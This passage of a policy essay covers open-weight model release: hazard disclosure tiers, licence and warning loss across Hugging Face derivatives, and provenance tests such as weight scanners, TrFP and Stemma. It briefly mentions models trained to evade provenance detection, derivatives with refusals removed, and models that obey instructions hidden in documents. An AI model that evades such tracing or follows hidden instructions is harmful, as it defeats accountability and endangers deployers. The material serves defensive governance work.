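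| Restricted | The full details | Vetted evaluators, hosts and likely targets | None, unless a recipient acts for D | None, unless somebody leaks it |

For most cyber capabilities, it is enough to publish a summary and give the details to people who can repair the affected software. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar approach for Chinese models, in which the US Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release and the cybersecurity agency CISA would issue alerts.

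For biology, restricted disclosure is the safer default. Developers could still publicly advise any company that offers the model to customers to filter questions about dangerous pathogens, without revealing how the model compares with others. But developers might call any embarrassing result an information hazard, so an outside evaluator should see the full results and confirm that the public version is fair.

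### The case for publishing the weights

In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic didn't sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The signatories don't all seem to agree on where the danger begins. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could be right even though OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open ones.

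The best argument for open weights is that defenders need them. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the OpenAI breach because safeguards kept the leading American models from helping. A partner programme like Z.ai's can serve large security firms during a delay, but it won't include a small hospital's IT department. D also has a good reason to run a model on its own computers, since its patients' letters then never leave the building. Cheung and Wang describe the same concern on a larger scale in Beijing, where officials want to run models on classified data without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off.

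Open release also helps people find flaws. Tse and colleagues note that it lets outside researchers check a developer's claims against the model itself, and that some research into how models work is impossible without the weights. Limited access for vetted researchers would preserve part of this benefit, but it would let the developer choose its own critics.

Gomes argues that if restrictions stop people from getting capable models through auditable channels, they will turn to informal copies or to suppliers in other countries. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither directly concerns open weights. His argument leaves room for some limits, because he expects fewer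 people to turn to other sources if governments pair restrictions with subsidised access to monitored computers. That combination would fit the yellow zone quite well.

Astral Codex Ten makes a political argument for waiting. Governments rarely make the sacrifices needed to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one, and AI will presumably make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first serious harm would then bring restrictions before the worst became possible. The article concedes that the argument's main weakness is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. A ban after the first attack also couldn't recall the models people had already downloaded.

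### When a warning could justify release

Much of this disagreement comes down to who would cause the harm. Let *A* be the expected harm that comes through careful holders who don't know about a hazard, and *M* the expected harm from people who seek it out, both counted on top of what existing models already make possible. Suppose a notice prevents a share *r* of the first kind and increases the second by a share *i*, because it helps attackers choose. With a notice, the expected harm is:

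(1 − *r*)*A* + (1 + *i*)*M*

Release makes sense if the benefits are greater than this. The numbers below are invented. In this example, the benefits are worth 35 units, and a notice halves accidental harm but increases deliberate harm by a tenth.

| Hazard | *A* | *M* | Harm without a notice | Harm with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions hidden in documents | 40 | 10 | 50 | 31 |
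| Can attack company networks | 20 | 40 | 60 | 54 |
| Gives real help with biological weapons | 1 | 100 | 101 | 110.5 |

In the first case, the notice turns a bad release into a good one, because most of the harm would come from people like D, who don't want to cause it. In the biological case, almost all the harm would come from people whom no notice will deter, and a public notice makes things slightly worse. The developer should keep that model's weights private, however good its documentation is.

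Network attacks are the hard case. On the table's figures, the developer shouldn't release the model. But the notice could also reach the likely targets, and if they used it to halve the deliberate harm, the total would fall from 54 to 32, which would justify release. Supporters of open weights tend to assume that defenders will act quickly enough to achieve this, while supporters of withholding doubt it. Browser makers can sometimes get a repair to most users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take months, and an attacker with the weights could strike before then.

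## Whether warnings and restrictions survive when models are modified

The case for releasing a model with a warning assumes that careful holders will see the warning. But many of them have a version that somebody else has fine-tuned, merged or compressed. Such a version keeps most of the original's abilities, and its download page includes the warning only if the uploader copied it. Nobody seems to have measured how often uploaders copy hazard warnings. Several research groups have measured what happens to licences, copyright notices and model cards, which depend on the same uploaders.

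### Restrictions across a million links

The largest study is *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They collected the pages of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. Most of the evidence for these links came from uploaders' tags, the text of model cards, and file names that show a compressed version. When GPT-5 read a sample of 417 pages, it found the same parent models about 94% of the time. Neither method can find a parent that nobody mentioned. The study would not have linked hobbyist C's file, which had a new name and no card, to software firm B's model, so it probably overestimates how often warnings and restrictions survive.

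Xu and colleagues then looked for restrictions on harmful uses, like those in the OpenRAIL and Llama licences. Their program searched each licence for phrases such as "must not" near words such as "malware" or "surveillance". If a page gave only the name of a well-known licence, the program used that licence's standard text. The researchers tested the program on 200 licences that a person and GPT-5 had labelled. It found 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

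They found 1,916 original models with restrictions of this kind, which had 133,812 descendants within ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. After *n* generations, the share is therefore:

0.5<sup>*n*/1.31</sup>

| Generations from the original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants that still show a restriction | 59% | 35% | 20% | 7% | 2% |

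These percentages come from a curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to their data, and it fits closely (R² = 0.98). The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all lost most of their restrictions, though at somewhat different speeds.

Merging models gives uploaders an opportunity to drop a restriction, because the parent models' terms may conflict. Among 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% of those whose parents had conflicting terms had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference is small and may partly reflect the models' ages, which the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

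### Models whose terms nobody can determine

Xu and colleagues also asked whether someone reading the public pages could work out which terms apply to a model. They sorted the models into four states:

- Decidable: the pages of the model and its ancestors give enough evidence for an answer.
- Inconsistent: the model has a permissive licence, but an ancestor's OpenRAIL licence requires its restrictions to continue.
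- Undecidable because evidence is missing: the model's own page has no licence that the researchers could classify.
- Undecidable because evidence is ambiguous: the model has a licence but an ancestor doesn't, or it merges models with conflicting terms and its page doesn't settle the conflict.

Xu and colleagues counted decidable and inconsistent models as those whose status a reader can determine. Their share was 38% after one generation, rose above half at times between the second and fourth, and fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. The researchers call the point where the share drops to 20% or less the "governance horizon", and put it at seven generations. That figure sounds more reassuring than it should, because a reader already can't determine the status of 62% of the models after one generation. With a cut-off of 40%, the horizon would be one generation.

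The share's rise after the first generation is odd. Perhaps many first-generation models are compressed copies uploaded in a hurry, while people prefer to build on models with better pages. Laufer and colleagues note that compressed versions are far less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants, which fits this explanation, but neither group tested it.

The 0.38 and the 59% measure different things. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result Apache 2.0, the restriction is gone. Yet the new model seems to count as decidable under the study's rules, because its page gives a clear answer, even if that answer is wrong. The researchers also counted each model once for the 0.38, but for the 59% they counted every pairing of a restricted original with a descendant, so a model with two restricted ancestors could count twice.

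### Why software records last longer

For comparison, Xu and colleagues traced licences through PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They started with 80,423 package releases under strict copyleft licences such as the GPL, then looked at the packages that depended on them, directly or indirectly. They scored each package from 0 for a permissive licence to 1 for a strict copyleft one.

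| Steps from the original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages: average restrictiveness score | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| AI models: share that still show a restriction (fitted) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Software does no better than models at the first step. The difference appears later, when the software score levels off and the models' share keeps falling. (The software score jumps to 0.78 at the sixth step, but only 80 packages are that far away.)

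Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way software records its dependencies. A Python package usually lists the other packages it needs instead of containing them, and the installer downloads each one, along with its licence, from its own page. If the author deletes a name from the list, the program will probably stop working. A fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, so it runs even if the uploader never mentions the parent.

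This explanation is convincing, but the comparison is only weak evidence for it. The researchers left out software packages with no recognisable licence but counted models with no licence as having lost their restriction, which makes software look better at keeping restrictions. Some of the later packages may also have copyleft licences because their developers prefer them, rather than because of anything the packages depend on.

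### What the simulated remedies achieved

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models without a recognisable licence. They varied the share of those models that each rule applied to, and ran each version 500 times. The table gives the average governance horizon in generations. Today the horizon is seven generations.

| Rule | 25% enforcement | 50% | 75% | 100% |
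|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model inherits its ancestors' strictest terms | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | Over 30 |
| The model inherits terms only if its ancestors agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | Over 30 |
| Every model must have declared terms | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | Over 30 |

The inheritance rules change nothing below 50% enforcement and almost nothing at 50%, because many undocumented models descend only from other undocumented models and so have nothing to inherit. Even at 75%, the result depends heavily on which models the rules happen to reach, and horizons range from seven generations to more than 30. Mandatory declaration also covers models with no documented ancestors, so it starts to help at 25%, though only slightly.

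For those models, the simulation fills in "restrictive" as the default. This moves the horizon further away because the models now have a label, whether or not it is true. A similar rule for hazards would put a warning on a harmless translation model because nobody knew its parent models. If hospital D saw the same warning on thousands of pages, it would soon ignore it. "Origin unknown, not tested" would be more accurate and more useful to D, although the simulation would count it as a failure.

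Uploaders could also satisfy a compulsory rule with meaningless text. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to turn the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models into bills of materials, structured lists of what a model consists of and what people know about it. Almost every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of these, or 0.22%, contained more than placeholder text. Some of the placeholders may have come from the tool itself, but a regulator who checked only whether the description field was filled in would still have passed nearly all the lists.

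### Shorter cards and looser licences

Laufer and colleagues' study of 1.86 million Hugging Face models compared licences in 320,065 pairs, each made up of a model and its derivative. The derivative had a different licence in 15% of pairs. About 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive company licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. For example, people who replaced Google's Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms require them to pass the same terms on.

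Nearly every model with a known parent or child has a model card, even if it is only a few characters long. But a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of child models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since the maker of a medical version doesn't need to repeat the parent's scores on mathematics tests. But software that writes a card from the training settings can't include an evaluator's finding of a dangerous capability, because the settings don't record it.

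Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, came closest to counting safety information in derivatives. To find fine-tuned models for an experiment, they collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models in January 2026 and filtered the model cards by keyword. An AI judge read the remaining 1,298 cards and found that 147 documented some safety-related aim or measure, or about 5% of all the derivatives. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353, or about 10%.

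By contrast, Chae and colleagues reported safety-specific fields for 75% of the most downloaded models. The real gap is probably smaller, because the two figures come from different methods and Chae and colleagues used very broad search terms. Even the 5% overstates how many cards contain warnings, because the judge also accepted cards that announced the removal of refusals. Han and Takahashi also had no reason to check whether any of the safety text came from the parent's card.

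Erfan and colleagues found a similar shortage across the models they examined, all with more than 100 downloads. Their lists included a licence for 73% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. The tool found no intended-use statement for any model. Such statements are a standard part of a model card, so the tool evidently missed some of what the cards contained.

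### From a model to an application

Many people use a model only through an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared the type of licence at each stage. In 62% of the chains, at least one stage had no declared licence.

The other 87,639 chains had a licence throughout. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every type with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Only 4.2% of licences written specifically for AI models survived the last stage. For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use BigCode's StarCoder model have dropped its type of licence and, with it, any visible sign of the forbidden uses.

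*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 124,278 chains of the same kind. It checked whether models and applications under three common permissive licences included the full licence text and copyright notice that those licences require. Only 3.2% of 4,077 models had both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, 7 (1.5%) had both.

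The researchers suggest that the design of the two sites explains much of the difference. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users usually just name the licence in the model card. If so, hosts can influence what uploaders include, and might be able to get them to include hazard notices too.

The same researchers then took the few datasets and models with complete paperwork and searched for their copyright notices in the models and applications built from them. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (6%). This comes closest to measuring whether a warning survives, because it tracks specific text. But 58 links is a small sample, and the search missed any reworded notices.

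The application figures also exaggerate how often hazard notices are lost. In both audits, the researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model under its full Hugging Face name. Every application in the sample therefore contains a pointer to the model's page, whatever the application's licence says. A programmer who reads the code can follow the pointer and find a warning there, but a nurse who uses the finished application almost certainly won't.

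Both audits cover an unusually well-documented minority, since only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | Step | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Model to derivative | The same licence, of any kind | 85% |
| Xu and colleagues | Restricted model to derivative | A visible restriction on use | 59% (fitted) |
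| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* | Dataset to model | The exact copyright notice | 28% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* | Model to application | The exact copyright notice | 6% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* | Model to application | An AI-specific type of licence | 4% |

The studies agree that people often fail to pass on obligations. Laufer and colleagues, and Jewitt and colleagues in *Don't Trust the Label*, found that people tend to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. *Permissive-Washing* shows that people usually fail to keep even the copyright notices that permissive licences require, though it didn't compare the two kinds of licence. The figures of 85% and 59% are compatible because Laufer and colleagues included permissive licences, while Xu and colleagues followed only restrictive ones and also counted a missing licence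 as a loss. Permissive licences make up more than 60% of those that uploaders report, and few people have a reason to replace them.

None of these percentages measures how often hazard notices survive. A restriction may still bind people legally after it disappears from a page, but a warning has to be on the page to inform its readers.

### What this implies for hazard notices

Hazard notices probably survive less often than restrictive licences. An uploader can keep a licence by entering its name in one field, and Xu and colleagues counted a licence as surviving if its name alone was kept. A hazard notice is a paragraph with no standard name, so the uploader has to find it and decide to copy it. Uploaders also know that breaking a licence can get them into legal trouble, but few have heard of a duty to pass on a warning.

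On the other hand, people often drop a restrictive licence because it limits what they or their users can do. A warning doesn't limit anyone, so they have less reason to drop it. Some uploaders will still leave the warning out because they want their model to look safe, while the maker of an "uncensored" version might keep it as an advertisement.

A notice that uploaders must copy by hand probably survives less than 59% of the time, and the 28% for copyright notices may be closer to the true rate. Hospital D's file is two generations from developer A's original. If 59% of notices survived each generation, about 35% of such files would still have A's warning, and if 28% did, about 8% would. These figures are only illustrations, because no one knows the true rate or whether it stays the same across generations.

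Over a long chain, a small fall in the share of transfers that include the warning greatly reduces the share of holders who have it. In the earlier example of ten rounds of copying, 60% of the 1,024 holders had the warning when 90% of transfers included it. If only 59% of transfers included it, about 10% of holders would have it. Laufer and colleagues found some real lineages with nearly 40 generations.

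But a warning doesn't have to be copied into each modified model if the model links to its original. A host could use that link to show the original's warning on the modified model's page, checking the source each time, much as Python's installer does. About 30% of Hugging Face models name a base model, and many of the rest are originals with no base model to name. This approach would still miss files like C's.

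### A study that would measure it directly

Researchers could use existing methods to measure how often hazard warnings survive when models are modified. They would start with perhaps twenty open-weight models whose own pages or model cards describe a specific hazard. gpt-oss-120b would qualify, since OpenAI warns deployers to filter its written reasoning before showing it to users. For each model, the researchers would also pick a neutral statement of about the same length, such as a hardware requirement, and check how often each is missing from the cards of modified versions. If both are missing equally often, uploaders are simply writing shorter cards. If the warning is missing more often, some uploaders are probably removing it on purpose.

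A separate group would include models such as Kimi K3, whose most important warning is on a government website. The researchers could then check whether outside findings ever reach the pages of derivative models.

They would draw random samples of derivatives from each generation and each kind of modification. To estimate a share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would need this many in each sample:

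1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

Researchers would need a larger sample where one account had uploaded hundreds of compressed models with the same template, because those pages reflect one decision. They should also record whether each derivative appeared before or after the warning, since an uploader can't copy a warning that doesn't exist yet. If a later generation has too few models for a full sample, they could examine all of them.

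Two people would read each card independently, without knowing which generation it came from, and choose one of these descriptions:

- The card describes the hazard as specifically as the original does.
- The card has only a vague version, such as "may produce harmful content".
- The card doesn't describe the hazard but has a working link to the original warning.
- The card calls the model safe without giving any test results.
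- The card doesn't mention the hazard at all.

Next, the researchers would repeat the original hazard test on some of the derivatives in each group to see whether they still have the dangerous capability. D is at risk if a derivative has kept the capability but lost the warning. If only the warning remains, D would just take some unnecessary precautions.

A host such as Hugging Face could then run an experiment on new uploads. When an uploader names a parent model that has a hazard notice, the host could randomly assign them today's form, a form with the parent's notice already filled in, or a page that displays the notice automatically. Researchers would compare how many pages in each group had an accurate notice and whether the notice carried over to models derived from those uploads. They would also ask a sample of downloaders what they knew about the hazard, because a notice can stay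 on a page without anyone reading it.

If most uploaders leave the filled-in notice alone, hosts have an easy remedy that needs no new law. If many delete it, hosts would do better to display it automatically. Neither approach would cover derivatives whose uploaders declare no parent model, so the researchers would also need to look for some of those by comparing weights. If most of the dangerous derivatives turned out to be in that group, better forms would do little to help.

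## Whether a copied or altered model can be matched to its warning

A warning that uploaders failed to copy can still help anyone who works out which model they have. Hospital D has hobbyist C's file, with a new name and no model card, and developer A's warning is somewhere online. Some ways of matching the file to the warning depend on records that A, C or software firm B chose to keep. Others require only the file, or only the model's answers.

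### Hashes and signatures

A can publish the warning with the model's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file. If a holder's copy gives the same code, it is exactly the file that A tested. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same code under SHA-256, the usual method.

Changing even one of a model's billions of numbers produces a completely different hash, so the holder can't tell from the hashes that the two files are nearly identical. Saving the same numbers in another file format has the same effect. Hashes can therefore match a warning to an exact copy, but D can conclude from a mismatch only that it doesn't have A's original file.

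A publisher can add their identity to a hash by signing it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets a publisher sign one list of hashes covering all of a model's files. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the signer trained the model or that the model is safe, and C could validly sign the compressed file. If each publisher also signed a statement naming the file they started from, D could trace the model from C to B to A, but not if any of them left the statement out.

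### Bills of materials

Software can follow such a chain automatically if everyone writes it in the same format. SPDX (2024) is an open standard for bills of materials, and version 3.0.1 covers AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software. CycloneDX is a similar standard. Neither has a field specifically for dangerous capabilities, but several existing fields could carry a hazard notice:

| What the notice needs | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
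|---|---|---|
| The exact file | Hash | Hashes |
| The parent model | Relationship, of the type "descendantOf" | Pedigree, under "ancestors" |
| The hazard in words | Limitation, or an Annotation | Technical limitations, or ethical considerations |
| A rating | Safety risk assessment | Ratings in a vulnerability entry |
| A link to later findings | ExternalRef | External references |

The link is probably the most useful field, because it can lead to a page that somebody keeps up to date. ND-CRANE's guide to the fields, *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, lists the limitation field as optional and taking a single piece of text. A warning about network attacks might therefore share it with a remark about poor Welsh. SPDX's AI profile does, however, require a licence entry for every AI package. The rating follows the EU's method for general product safety, and its categories differ from those proposed for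 the AI Act, according to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page. D couldn't tell from a rating of "high" what to guard against.

An uploader can leave out a bill of materials as easily as a model card, but software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Their program uses the names of the settings in a model's configuration file and the tags on its page to predict missing details, such as the licence or whether somebody fine-tuned or compressed the model. It predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time. With the gaps filled, the researchers could see how each model was made in 131,788 chains of models, up from 31,795.

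Semantic fingerprinting relies on the links between models that uploaders have declared and doesn't test parentage itself. It might identify C's file as a compressed model, but it couldn't connect the file to A. It also couldn't reliably predict a hazard field, because two models with identical settings can have very different abilities.

### Finding a parent from the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Two models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, use this difference in a free scanner that works as follows:

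1. The program reads weights from fixed positions in the file, about 100 to 300 megabytes for a model that takes up 15 gigabytes.
2. It compares them with weights from the same positions in 37 well-known original models, along with broader statistical patterns that survive heavier training.
3. It combines the comparisons into a probability that the models are related.
4. It reports a match at 90% or more, and an unresolved family resemblance between 50% and 90%.

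Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parent models. They excluded two that the program wasn't designed to handle. It found the right parent for the other 13 and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It also matched a compressed copy of a Mistral model to the original. The copy had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

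The scanner can't read the main weights in two common compressed formats, GPTQ and AWQ. It also found no match for a model that somebody had extended from 32 layers to 48. A merged model is even harder to match, though a companion tool can estimate each parent's share if the user supplies the likely parents. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool's estimates were within about one percentage point.

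*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrFP, a method that compares two models by running them instead of comparing their weights directly. A language model processes text in layers, each of which changes the model's internal representation of the text. TrFP gives both models the same 200 short texts and measures how strongly each layer changes the representation, how that strength varies between layers, and how far the representation has moved overall. It counts the models as related if the resulting patterns have a similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means identical.

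TrFP correctly identified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs in a test of 56 models. Three older methods, which compare the representations themselves, wrongly matched between 71% and 100% of the unrelated pairs at the same cut-off. These methods give nearly every pair a high score, so a higher cut-off would have produced fewer false matches. But for at least one of them, no cut-off would have separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, because some unrelated pairs scored higher than some related ones.

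The average similarity between a model and its derivative under TrFP was above 0.99 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning (removing parts of the model), 0.88 after compression and 0.81 after merging. Tang and colleagues also trained models to escape detection. These models escaped it on texts the attacker knew but not on texts the tester had kept secret. To catch people who hide a model's origin, a public register that used TrFP would therefore have to keep its test texts private and run the comparisons itself.

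Other tests measure how likely a resemblance is to arise by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports a method that identified every related pair among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models. For models of a standard design, the method also gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that models with separate origins would resemble each other this strongly. Such a test doesn't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to guess the original from the models alone, which was right in 22 of 25 trials in one setting and 15 of 25 in another. Release dates are usually better evidence of which model came first.

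### Finding a parent from the answers

People who use a model through a website can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send thousands of random unfinished texts to the unknown model, the suspected parent and a set of control models. They count how often the suspected parent and each control give the same next word or word fragment as the unknown model. They identify the suspect as the parent only if it agrees with the unknown model significantly more often than every control.

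On two collections with over 600 models in total, this method found 80 to 90% of derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were right. Almost all its matches were right when the tester already had one particular parent in mind. It can make mistakes when separately developed models resemble each other because they do the same job. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models, so this is a concern for anyone testing B's. Accuracy also depends on the controls. With only four chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were right.

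In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for shared mistakes, much as a teacher who suspects copying compares wrong answers. They pick 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in the same way, preferring mistakes that an unrelated model doesn't make. They then ask the unknown model each question four times, reordering the options each time, and count how often it makes the same mistake.

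In a test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching at most 1% of unrelated ones. An older method, by Nikolić and colleagues, found only 19% under the same limit. Much of the difference came from formatting, because many of the models received questions wrapped in chat instructions. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma overall. An evaluator should therefore check that a test works with the question format the unknown model receives.

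These accuracy figures all come from models smaller than those like Kimi K3. The largest model has about 14 billion weights in the main tests by Tang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, and 4 billion in those by Nikolić and colleagues. The reasons for the resemblance should apply to larger models too, but there is least evidence for the models with the most serious warnings.

### Marks placed in the weights

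A developer can make a model easier to match later by marking its weights before release. For example, it can train the model to memorise a random string, then check whether a suspect model has memorised it too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) mentions this option but proposes a test that requires no mark. Later training examples leave stronger traces in a model than earlier ones, so a developer that kept a record of its training run can check a suspect model's text for traces of that run.

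Marks often don't survive changes to a model. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which fine-tuning, merging, pruning and compression could each make current watermarks undetectable. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes tests of a newer mark against the same four changes. But Casper and colleagues found no standard test for combinations of changes, and D's file has been through two, since B fine-tuned the model before C compressed it. They also found that the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025 didn't mention any method for tracing models. Nobody can add a mark to copies already in circulation, so this approach can help only with future releases.

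### False warnings on a host with two million models

A host could run one of these tests on every model it stores and attach A's warning to each match. Casper and colleagues think current methods can't produce a full family tree of the models on a site like Hugging Face, because it would take millions of comparisons and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Checking for descendants of one dangerous model is easier. At two minutes per model, roughly what Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner needs, checking two million models would take one computer 7.6 years, or 100 computers four weeks.

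False matches are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 2,000 of the two million models descend from A's, and that the host uses a test with Stemma's error rates. It would find 0.878 × 2,000 = 1,756 of them. It would also wrongly match up to 1% of the other 1,998,000 models, which is 19,980. Only about one warning in twelve would be right. The table shows how this changes with a lower false-match rate:

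| False-match rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,756 | 19,980 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,756 | 1,998 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1,756 | 200 | 90% |

This estimate of correct warnings is optimistic, because a stricter cut-off would normally miss more real descendants. False warnings also increase with the number of dangerous models the host tests for. If it tested for descendants of 100 dangerous models at the 1% rate, it would produce about two million false warnings, an average of one for every model on the site.

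Tests on the weights may do much better, but the published trials are too small to prove it. Zero false matches in 107 comparisons is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, which would mean some 55,000 false warnings. For TrFP's 672 unrelated pairs, the corresponding limit is about 0.45%, or 9,000 false warnings. The true rates are probably much lower, because unrelated weights resemble each other so little. If a test gave exact p-values, a host could accept only matches with a p-value below one in ten million. It would then expect 0.2 false matches across the whole site, as long as the test's assumptions held. The host could use a quick test to pick out candidates and a stricter one to confirm them.

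D has a much easier task than the host, because it has only one file to check. If D already thought it as likely as not that the file came from A's model, a match with Stemma's error rates would raise that probability to:

0.878 / (0.878 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

### Descent and danger

D can learn from a correct match where its model came from, but not whether the model can still attack a network. Training can greatly change what a model does while leaving its origin easy to recognise. Code Llama, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens to make it better at programming, yet TrFP gave the two a similarity of 0.9993. Someone could add a dangerous skill in the same way, and a near-perfect match with a harmless parent wouldn't reveal it.

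A model can also lose abilities when it is altered. Tang and colleagues matched a 7-billion-weight Llama model to pruned versions with 1.3 billion weights, at a similarity of about 0.88. A model that has lost four-fifths of its weights may well have lost its parent's most demanding skills. A match is therefore a reason to test for the capability, or to take precautions if nobody can test for it, but it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

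The opposite error is harder to prevent, because a student model can acquire some of its teacher's abilities through distillation without inheriting any of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no comparison of weights can detect this. Zhang and colleagues did test distilled models, but each had started from the weights of the model they were looking for. Judging by its name, one was a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. A parentage test would connect it to the Mistral model, whose warnings might not cover an ability learned from the DeepSeek model.

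Casper and colleagues think testing for traces of a training run might eventually help with distillation. For now, a deployer can learn about the teacher only if the student's maker names it. Even a reliable system for matching weights would not identify the teacher, so evaluators need to test popular new models directly, whether or not they descend from a model with a warning.

### What hospital D could do with C's file

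Suppose C's file is in GGUF, a common format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. D could use some of the methods today:

| Method | What D would learn | Can D use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whether the download is identical to C's upload | Yes |
| Signature or bill of materials | Nothing, because C supplied neither | No |
| Details stored inside the file | The model's design, and its parent if C's software recorded it | Yes |
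| Scan of the weights | Probably that the file descends from A's model | Yes, if A's model is available for comparison |
| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | Probably the same | With specialist help and a copy of A's model |
| Layer patterns (TrFP) | Probably the same | With specialist help and a copy of A's model |
| Mark in the weights | Whether A's mark survived | Only if A added one and offers a way to check it |

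D should first check the file's metadata, where the software that makes GGUF files can record the original model's name. If that doesn't help, D's technical staff can run Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner, which reads GGUF files and works on an ordinary laptop. It would probably name A's model if that is among the 37 originals in its database. Otherwise D would have to guess likely parents from the model's design and compare them one at a time. The published evaluation doesn't include a model fine-tuned and then compressed into GGUF, so D should treat the result as strong evidence but not proof.

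If a copy is heavily compressed, the scanner also can't reliably tell whether it came from A's original or from a lightly fine-tuned version. D might find A's warning about network attacks without realising that B had trained the model further and perhaps weakened its safeguards, so D would need to test the model's refusals itself.

If the scanner finds no match, D still doesn't know whether the model is safe. The parent may be missing from the database, somebody may have altered the model too heavily for the scanner to match it, or the model may have learned its skills through distillation. D should take the same precautions as for any file of unknown origin.
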